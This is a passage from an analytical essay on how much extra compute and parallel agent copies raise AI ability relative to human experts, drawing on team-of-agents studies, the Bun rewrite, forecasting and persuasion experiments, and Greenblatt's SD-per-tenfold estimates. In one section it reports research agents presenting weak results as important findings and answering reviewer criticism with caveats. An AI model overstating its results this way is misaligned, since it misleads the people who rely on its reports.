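
Sometimes even a scaffold is unnecessary. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi quotes a report that two older models, working in ordinary chat windows, had proved one of Astra's results, the existence of "nonsofic" groups in algebra. The proof required no change to the older models' parameters, but someone had to give them the right problem.

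These examples make the older models look better than they were. After Astra's success, users knew that an AI system could solve the problem, which is a valuable hint when hundreds of problems are open. People also hear about the problems that older models turned out to solve, but rarely about those they still can't. Genewein and colleagues think that extra computation at the time of use can improve the performance of today's models only to a fairly limited extent before it levels off.

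### Teams compared with single agents

Dividing a job among agents is more complicated than having each agent attempt all of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinating agent assigned and checked work. In the third, the agents discussed the task among themselves, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some discussion. The researchers tested these arrangements with up to nine models on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. They kept the instructions and tools the same and matched the computing budgets, so a single agent got more rounds of work than each member of a team.

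The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team changed the average success rate relative to a single agent.

| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing real software problems | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | −39% | −70% |

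In financial analysis, a single agent solved 34.9% of the tasks and a team with a coordinator solved 63.1%. The work was easy to divide because several agents could investigate different sources at once, while a single agent went through them in turn and ran out of rounds before it had covered enough.

The steps in each *Minecraft* task had to be done in order. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages. The success rate was 56.8% for a single agent and 34.6% for the best kind of team.

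Teams also lose information in messages, because each agent sees only what the others send it, while a single agent has its whole history available. From the agents' work records, Kim and colleagues estimated that mistakes created about 17 times as much extra work in teams with no checks on the agents' outputs as they did for a single agent, and about four times as much in teams with a coordinator. The effect on final results was far smaller, with teams failing 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

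Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this held generally, teams would help least with work that a system already does well. But the study used only six sets of tasks, and in *Minecraft*, where the single agent had a high success rate, the work also had to be done in order, so it is hard to tell which of the two made teams do worse. Their formula explains only 37% of the variation in results, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held out for testing. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and the software results rest on only 20 problems for each combination.

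The matched budgets also limit how far the results apply to millions of copies. Kim and colleagues measured whether dividing a fixed amount of computation among several agents helps, but in the many-copies argument, the group has far more computation than any individual. An inefficient team could still be worth running if nothing else could do the job.

However, waste can grow with team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on building applications, the number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose again. Larger teams could still be useful despite using more tokens per agent. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares this kind of trade-off to the growth of firms, where each additional member brings drawbacks as well as benefits.

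### A large software job that divided well

Bun is a widely used set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the translation.

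The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how the developer organised the main part of the job. He forbade the agents to run slow commands, including Rust's build tool, and had 64 of them work at once, 16 in each of four separate copies of the code. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and two further reviews checked each change for faults before the agents saved it. None of the code compiled into a working program yet. The agents fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 more hours.

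According to *The Rustification of Bun*, the whole project took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. If he is right, the agents were about 33 times faster. Sumner has an interest in the result, but the product is in use. He reported that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had been running on the new version since June and that hardly anyone had noticed. Willison (2026), a software developer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it was running on the new version.

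Translation suits a large team unusually well. The old program defined what each part had to do, so agents could work on different files without agreeing on a design, and the compiler then listed many of their mistakes. The agents finished far faster than a human team could have, but good engineers could have written the same code given enough time. The agents also depended on a skilled organiser. Willison called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and most of the sophistication was in how Sumner divided and checked the work. Nobody has shown that the agents would have organised the work as well as Sumner did.

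### Research without an automatic grader

When there is no existing program to copy and no compiler to report mistakes, agents have done much worse. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up their findings. It was given the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate computing time for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

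The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. They understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as important findings. The original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

More computation would not have helped these agents much, because they spent less than half of their budget for model calls. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its developer's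 own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. The papers also had to be good enough for a leading conference, a standard that plenty of work by professional researchers does not meet. Still, the failures are informative because they occurred in parts of the job that no automatic test covers. Kirgis and colleagues list several other experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small model faster.

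A developer could run the same test with a thousand agents. If one of them chose a good experiment, the AI reviewers might recognise it, since they were fairly good at finding faults in bad ones. Whether any agent would choose a good experiment depends on how much the agents' judgement varies between attempts, and Kirgis and colleagues' three runs failed in very similar ways.

### How the slowest part limits the whole job

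Suppose a job takes an engineer ten hours, nine for programming and one for a meeting with a customer. If AI does the programming 50 times faster, the nine hours shrink to about 11 minutes. The meeting still takes an hour, so the whole job takes about 71 minutes and goes about 8.5 times faster, not 50. In general, if a fraction f of the work goes s times faster and the rest does not change, the overall gain is:

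1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.9, even infinitely fast programming could make the job only ten times faster. With f = 0.99 and s = 50, the gain would be about 34-fold. So once AI does most of a job quickly, the remaining slow part matters more than any further increase in speed or number of copies. In the Bun project, for example, the agents wrote the new code in about two of the 11 days, so a million agents that wrote it instantly would have saved only those two days.

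People can sometimes rearrange a job so that the slow part matters less. Sumner did this by stopping the agents from building the program as they wrote it and leaving the compiler errors until the end. A company with cheap AI engineers might likewise test a hundred designs on simulated customers before meeting with a real one. The formula doesn't account for rearranging the job, so it can understate the gain. But some delays are hard to avoid, such as waiting a year to see whether users renew their contracts.

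Speed is more useful than copies for work that has to be done in order. In the *Minecraft* tests, a single agent with more rounds did better than a team with the same total budget. But a fast agent can waste its extra time, as the research agents did when they stopped early.

### When many average workers match one exceptional worker

A large enough group of average workers can outdo an exceptional one when the job splits into parts that each of them can do. No engineer could have translated Bun by hand in 11 days, and the gain there was mainly in speed.

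Average workers can also match an exceptional one on a single hard problem if a cheap and reliable check can pick out their best attempt. How good that attempt is depends on how much their attempts vary. Suppose a median engineer's designs vary in quality a third as much as average quality varies between engineers. If both follow a bell curve, the best of 100 designs would be about 0.8 SD above the median engineer's average, and the best of a million would be about 1.6 SD above it, near the 95th percentile of engineers. The best of ten million engineers is 5.2 SD above the median. If attempts varied as much as engineers do, the best of a million would be 4.9 SD up, close to the best engineer alive. Nobody has measured this variation for a weakly human-level system, and it probably differs a lot between tasks.

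A group of average workers does much worse when the job depends on one idea that none of them has, or on a judgement that none of them can check. The research agents needed a better experiment but didn't find one, even though they had money left and the reviewers' criticism was correct. Copies of a single model are especially disadvantaged here because they tend to share blind spots. If a thousand copies of KataGo voted on every move, they would probably still lose to a human amateur who had learned to build the ring.

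## Fields outside games where AI systems have reached or passed experts

Chess engines kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the world champion. Outside games, AI systems have reached expert level in several fields, in some of them only in 2026. They might now go far beyond the experts, improve slightly on them, or level off. It is often hard to tell which is happening, because many tests can't measure improvement much beyond the level of the best people.

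### Image classification and medical scans

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In a yearly contest that began in 2010, programs had to name what each picture showed, choosing from 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture and was scored correct if any of them matched the label.

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), image classifiers took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, but only three more to reach that of a trained one. The best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. The human levels were measured on very few people. Five untrained volunteers had a median error rate of 19%, and the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred images had an error rate of 5.1%. Hardly anyone practises this task seriously,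 so a dedicated expert might do better than this.

Programs then slowly extended their lead. By 2017 the best had about half the human error rate, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, and AI Impacts reports slower gains from then until 2020. The slowdown is weak evidence of a limit on what the programs can do, because around 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. When researchers sorted the mistakes of a program with a 3.3% error rate, only 43% were clearly errors by the program. In other cases the label was wrong, or the program had given a reasonable alternative, such as "monitor" for an image labelled "desktop computer". The program's true error rate was therefore nearer 1.4%. On such a test, a program that identifies every image correctly still loses points, and one that has learned the labellers' habits can score higher.

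Wrong labels are harder to catch in retinal scans, which doctors use to look for eye disease caused by diabetes, than in photographs, which anyone can check by looking again. The reference answer for a scan is usually the judgment of one or more eye doctors, so a program that detects a sign of disease they all missed is marked wrong. A perfect score would show only that the program agrees with the doctors. To show that it detects disease they miss, researchers need an independent outcome, such as whether the patient's sight got worse.

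A profession can keep growing after a machine matches its members at their best-known task, so employment figures are no substitute for measuring how AI compares with experts. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says in slides on the subject that this growth doesn't seem to be due to any identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI.

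### Mathematics and programming

Written contests compare AI systems with very able people on new problems. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, secondary-school students attempt six problems over two days. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI system had solved five of that year's six, scoring 35 points out of 42. That was the threshold for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the contestants won. Five students had perfect scores, so the systems were level with very good contestants and behind the best. Two months later, at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the best team of university students solved 11 of the 12 problems, while Google DeepMind's models solved 10 and OpenAI's solved all 12.

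Both contests are for students. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, is closer to professional work, though every problem has a definite answer that a program can check. When the set launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected and slightly smaller set. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but corrections alone could hardly explain so large a rise.

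A nearly perfect score shows that a system is at least good enough for the test, but not how much better it is. A professor and a bright twelve-year-old may both get full marks on a school arithmetic test. Likewise, a system that solved all 12 problems in the programming contest could not have shown whether it could solve harder ones.

Astra solved only two of the 68 unsolved Erdős problems on its first attempts, which gives a rough upper bound on its mathematical ability. Unlike the Tier 4 problems, whose writers knew the answers, these had no known answers. So in about 14 months, AI went from failing most hard problems that specialists could answer to solving nearly all of them, and then solved a few that no specialist had answered. AI therefore appears to be well past the typical expert. These results are weaker evidence of how it compares with the best mathematicians, who also choose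 which problems to work on and invent the theories that others use.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and human experts persuade people. In their main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people relative to that group.

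| Human persuaders | Their average effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten stances, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average then rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

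The best individual didn't match the AI either, with an estimated effect of 9.9 points against the AI's 13.9 in the same experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a new recruit from any of these groups would have less than a one in a thousand chance of beating the AI. On a bell curve, that puts the AI more than three standard deviations above each group's average.

However, almost all of this lead came from speed. A debater's typical message was 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness for both people and AI. Accurate claims were not noticeably more persuasive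 than inaccurate ones.

Message for message, the AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. This comparison may slightly understate its ability, because it was instructed to persuade by giving information, which may work poorly in short messages. But if persuasion depends on the quantity of text, reading speed will soon become the limit. Someone who reads 240 words a minute already needs over a minute to read each of the AI's messages, and an AI that wrote ten times as much would probably not be ten times as persuasive.

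Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could change what people do. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with the AI to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The results also concern text messages between strangers. A doctor whom the patient trusts, or a good salesperson talking in person, might do much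 better than these debaters.

### Forecasting

Entrants in forecasting contests estimate the probability of events such as an election result or a military attack, and are scored once the outcome is known. *Superforecasters* are people with an exceptional record in such contests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Human forecasting skill therefore varies widely, and AI systems seem to have reached the top of the human range only in 2026.

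The forecasting site Metaculus compared its professional forecasters with AI systems every quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals won each time, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that their lead was statistically significant in three of the four quarters. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still rated the professionals ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

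Results from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions, suggest a faster change. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an AI winning the summer cup at only 15%, but an AI won it on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

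With only fifty questions, placings depend a lot on luck. The Preseen system that came third in spring was fortieth at one point in the summer. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen describes tournament placings as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses many more questions, some drawn from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who always gave 80% to what turned out to be the right answer would score 0.04, and a perfect one would score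 zero. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters scored about 0.039 on the market questions in March 2026, and the best AI scored 0.059.

By July several AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system's overall accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', and on market questions it ranks above their median forecast. The institute says the results fit parity better than outperformance. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time.

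Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects that the AI systems could see the market prices and may have copied them. Its *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, estimated how much information leading models' forecasts contained that the price did not already reflect. Over two years of ForecastBench rounds, the amount stayed near zero and did not rise with scale, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round with published human forecasts. If that is right, larger models have become better at using market prices but not at judging events. The analysis is self-published, though, and nobody has yet checked it independently.

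Some AI forecasters have made money, which is hard to do by copying market prices. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander attributes such gains partly to speed and diligence, since an AI can check hundreds of small markets for mispriced bets every week. People also hear more about the winners than about the losers. Speed also seems to be the main advantage in tournaments. The forecaster who works with Preseen says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

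### How much better forecasts could get

An AI system may match the best forecasters because it is still improving and will pass them, or because nobody can forecast much better. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. The study's markets predicted sports results and film revenues only 3–6% more accurately than simple statistical models did. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather.

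Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable, using salary caps and other rules to even out the teams. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a fifty-fifty guess by 0.13 Brier points, while the sports markets beat it by 0.04. He then makes three rough guesses about the best possible forecaster, each based on an earlier advance. The guesses use a scale where an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100.

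| If the best AI improved on people as much as... | Its score | Its forecast for an event that will happen, when a market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple statistics | 56 | 54% |
| the best human team improved on ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs improved on champions | 85 | 62% |

Alexander admits that these figures are rough, and he used AI to help calculate them. Even so, they show how a system could be far better than every human forecaster on a relative scale and still be wrong about many events. The difference between 50% and 54% might make an investor rich but hardly matter to a government deciding whether to prepare for a war.

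He puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%. He estimates that the best systems scored about 31 in July 2026 and that AI forecasters had been gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would take more than two years to reach even 56, so a few more tournaments are unlikely to show where the ceiling is.

AI has not caught up with experts in every kind of forecasting. Conditional questions, which matter most for decisions, ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as whether cutting police budgets would raise crime. The Forecasting Research Institute found that earlier AI systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts at the institute think current systems are probably still behind top superforecasters.

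### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They accept that programs far surpass people at chess, and attribute this to how slowly people calculate. They think few real-world tasks depend on speed in this way. They argue that in many other tasks, chance causes errors that no intelligence could avoid, and people already perform close to the limit this sets.

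*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, counts these predictions among those that have already been falsified or soon will be. The evidence on forecasting does not yet support that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor were comparing AI especially with teams of trained people using simple tools, and so far AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters and won one tournament.

The persuasion results count more heavily against them. Strictly, they don't refute the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion and very little by giving away part of £1. The 2025 essay had already discounted a similar experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity by choice. But an AI could hardly have raised three times as much as professional fundraisers if humans were close to the limit of persuasion in general. Speed also turned out to matter a great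 deal in persuasion by text. Even so, nobody has shown that AI is better than a skilled con artist at getting people to harm themselves. When Kapoor and Narayanan defended the essay in their newsletter in May 2026, they concentrated on jobs and the misuse of AI rather than on these two predictions.

Alexander and Reeves disagree about what a plateau in forecasting would mean for other fields. Alexander thinks it would suggest that the human level may be special after all. Reeves expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things, just not forecasting in particular", and compares the test to asking whether AI can beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure chance. Reeves has the better argument for software engineering. Whether a program runs correctly and quickly is not a matter of chance, so a limit on predicting elections would be weak evidence of a limit on how good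 code can get. It would be stronger evidence of a limit on the parts of an engineer's job that depend on guessing what customers will want.

### Which fields are missing, and what caused the gains

The fields in which AI has demonstrably passed experts are an unrepresentative sample because their results are easy to score. Contest problems have correct answers, forecasts can be checked against events, and persuasion can be measured at the end of each conversation. Such scores make it possible to prove that a system is better than people, and they also make the system easier to train. The agents did badly where no such score exists, as in the research papers that Kirgis and colleagues had experts review. An engineer's job includes both kinds of work, so a record drawn mostly from fields with clear scores will tend to overstate how far scaling would improve performance across the whole job.

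These histories also don't isolate the effect of scale. Between the first and last Tier 4 scores, developers changed their models, training methods and the amount of reasoning per problem. The forecasting companies add scaffolds to the underlying models, and Alexander quotes a Metaculus estimate that these help about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. Some companies also combine models from several developers or pay for data that ordinary chatbots can't access.

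Demonstrations by AI companies are even harder to interpret. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and several co-authors noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not said how many attempts went into writing it.

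All of these changes count as known techniques, so the mixture doesn't weaken the evidence that such techniques can take AI past experts in some fields. But it does make it impossible to tell how much of the gain came from growth in compute. Tier 4 scores rose by more than 90 percentage points in 14 months, while effective compute grew roughly tenfold. It would be a mistake to credit the whole rise to that growth, because developers may also have trained their systems specifically for this kind of problem.

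## Estimates of what a tenfold increase in effective compute buys

A few forecasters have tried to estimate directly how much ability a tenfold increase in effective compute adds, in units that apply to both people and machines. The most explicit attempt is *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He calls it more speculative and confusing than his usual writing, and many of its numbers are guesses, but he explains where the main ones come from, so readers can check them.

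### Copies, speed and rank

A developer with better algorithms can run more copies of a system, run each copy faster or make each copy more capable. Greenblatt expects developers to do some of each. He guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute lets a developer do all three at once, with three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. A 20-fold improvement in rank would take a software engineer from 1,000th best in the world to 50th.

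No rank is higher than first, so Greenblatt extends the scale by imagining more Earths. A system that ranks tenfold better than the best engineer would match the best engineer found across ten Earths. He thinks the 20-fold rule holds roughly from the top quarter of a profession upwards.

His main example begins when AI systems have just taken over all the research at an AI company. He guesses that the company could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher, and that a year of their work on algorithms would be worth six tenfold increases in effective compute. The company would then have about 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, and it would take about ten million Earths to produce a human AI researcher as good as one of these copies.

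Greenblatt offers a second version of the model, which replaces the 20-fold gain in rank with a gain of about 1.2 SD. The two versions differ because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end. In a profession of two million people, someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone at 2 SD about 50,000th, at 3 SD about 2,700th and at 4 SD about 63rd. Moving from 1 SD to 2 SD therefore improves a person's rank sixfold, and from 3 SD to 4 SD more than 40-fold. A gain of 1.2 SD improves rank about 20-fold for someone who starts 1.5 SD above the median, less for those who start lower and more for those who start higher.

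Greenblatt thinks SDs are the better unit overall. He suspects they make progress look too fast around the level of the very best people, because AI has historically taken a while to cross that part of the range. He thinks the rank version makes progress look too slow above that level, as in Go. The best Go program that developers could build today might be three to eight tenfold increases in effective compute beyond the first program to beat the best human. With three, the rank version would make it equal to the best player on 8,000 Earths, but Greenblatt believes it would easily beat the best player on a billion Earths.

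### Evidence from exams and contests

For language models, Greenblatt converts each model's percentile among human test-takers into SDs. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the gain was 0.5 SD on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and 1.2 on the LSAT, which is for law schools. On the GRE, for graduate schools, it was 1.0 in mathematics and 1.4 in verbal reasoning. On a school calculus exam it was 1.9, which brings the average of the five to 1.2 SD. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the average gain was 0.8 to 1.2 SD per tenfold increase.

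The largest of these gains is almost four times the smallest, so the average depends heavily on which exams are included. A model close to full marks also can't show its full improvement, as Greenblatt points out for verbal reasoning. More seriously, exam scores may not rise at the same rate as professional skill. Exams are short and have known answers, and the internet is full of practice questions for them. An engineer's skill includes judgement that can't be tested in three hours.

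His other comparison uses three OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each model was about 1 SD better than the one before it on both Codeforces, a programming contest website, and the AIME mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt considers a tenfold increase from o1-preview to o1 no more than plausible.

The contests are harder than the exams, so they are better evidence about the upper part of the human range. But a program can check every contest answer, so a tenfold increase in RL that adds 1 SD on contests could add much less to a model's skill at designing a payment system. These models are evidence mainly about RL, though, and a developer who also expanded pretraining might gain more from the same total compute.

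### Brain size and intelligence

Greenblatt's highest estimate comes from people. Those with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests, so he asks what would happen if the trend continued up to a brain ten times the normal size. He takes one SD of brain volume to be 12% and assumes that it goes with 0.3 SD of IQ. Multiplying by 1.12 about 20 times gives a tenfold increase, so the gain is 20 × 0.3, or 6 SD. In general, it is:

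SDs per tenfold increase = r × ln(10) / ln(1 + s)

Here r is the correlation between brain volume and intelligence, and s is one SD of brain volume as a fraction of the average.

Greenblatt's correlation is somewhat high. The largest meta-analysis, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), combined 86 studies with over 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24. The researchers also repeated the analysis with many different choices of data and method. Most reasonable choices gave values in the mid-0.20s, and the extremes were 0.10 and 0.37. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers are more likely to report strong correlations than weak ones.

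A single large sample avoids some of the problems of combining studies. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and general intelligence among middle-aged and older British adults. One SD of brain volume in their data was about 9.5% of the average, compared with Greenblatt's 12%. The smaller SD raises his estimate, because a tenfold increase then spans more SDs. The table shows the formula with both corrections.

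| Correlation used | SD gained if one SD of volume is 12% | SD gained if it is 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (Greenblatt) | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.276 (Cox and colleagues) | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.24 (Pietschnig and colleagues) | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.10 (their lowest result) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.37 (their highest result) | 7.5 | 9.4 |

The two corrections roughly cancel, so Greenblatt's estimate stays at about 6 SD with better data. The calculation also has larger problems that a more accurate correlation would not fix.

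Greenblatt's estimate of 6 SD depends on how brains are matched with computers. A developer with ten times the training compute usually trains a model about three times as large on about three times as much text. If brain size corresponds to model size, tenfold more compute is therefore like a brain about three times as large. That is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate falls to 3 SD. He considers several other adjustments, such as the possibility that larger brains have more connections per cell, and ends up with a range of 2 to 6 SD.

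A correlation also doesn't show what would happen if someone enlarged a brain. Some evidence suggests that size itself matters. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports that genes for a larger head in infancy are associated with better performance on intelligence tests. But men's brains are about 1.4 SD larger than women's, and Cox and colleagues describe the difference in average intelligence as little to none. If volume worked as the formula assumes, that size difference would produce a gap of about 6 IQ points. Other features of the brain must therefore be able to make up for size, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review of this research, notes that size alone does not reveal how complex a brain is.

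The weakest part is the extrapolation. Nearly all healthy adults have brains within about a third of the average size, and the calculation extends the trend to ten times the average. Greenblatt compounds the 12% at each step, so reaching ten times the average takes 20 steps. If each step instead added a fixed 12% of the average brain, it would take 75 steps and the gain would be 22 SD. The two assumptions fit the data almost equally well within the human range. The brain evidence is therefore a reason to take estimates well above 1 SD seriously, but it doesn't show how far above 1 SD the gain would be.

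### Evidence from AlphaGo Zero's training

During AlphaGo Zero's first, shorter training run, its rating rose from 2,400 at hour 15 to 4,000 at hour 40. A rating of 2,400 is roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player, and 4,000 is somewhat better than the best human. Greenblatt estimates this as a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations (SD) among Go players for a little less than three times the training, or more than 4 SD per tenfold increase in training.

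Greenblatt lists several reasons to think this figure is too high. It compares two moments in one training run rather than two separate runs that each use their compute as well as possible, and the final, larger network seems to have needed more compute to cross the same range. The original AlphaGo, which started from human games, probably crossed it more slowly as well. The program also searches before each move, and he thinks the gain without search might be closer to 1 SD. He settles on a range of 2 to 4 SD.

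The evidence from language models therefore suggests a gain of about 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute, and the evidence from brains and Go suggests 2 to 6 SD. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 SD is mostly the language-model figure, raised a little by the others. That weighting is sensible for a question about language models, but it makes the estimate depend mainly on a handful of exams and contests.

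Greenblatt also describes a method that needs none of these comparisons, which is to measure how long AI systems take to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the best few. He puts that gap at about 3 SD. If closing it took two years, five more years at the same pace would add two and a half times as much, or about 7.5 SD. This would be much better evidence, since it would come from the right kind of system doing the right kind of work, but it will be available only after a system has closed the gap.

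### From the median engineer to the best of two million

Greenblatt's estimate applies to a different situation from that of the median engineer. It concerns better algorithms that AI systems discover after automating AI research, and those systems start close to the best humans.

Whether the increase comes from better algorithms or more hardware matters most for the number of copies and their speed. A better algorithm can make a system more capable and also reduce the compute needed to run it. A larger training run usually produces a larger system, which takes more compute to run. With ten times as many chips and a system three times as large, a developer could run about three times as many copies, as in Greenblatt's model, but each copy would probably be slower rather than faster.

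The gain in ability from each tenfold increase depends on how capable the system already is. Greenblatt expects the gain to rise towards the brain-based figures as AI systems become quite superhuman, and he has said his estimate for today's systems would probably be substantially lower than 1.2 SD. A system at the median of a profession would be somewhere in between.

The next table therefore uses several values for the gain from each tenfold increase. It is arithmetic, not a forecast by Greenblatt or anyone else. The calculation assumes that skill follows a bell curve, and that a system starts at the median of a profession of two million people and gains the same number of SDs with every tenfold increase. The values run from 0.5 SD, which matches the smallest gain in the exams, to 3 SD, which is in the middle of the range for Go.

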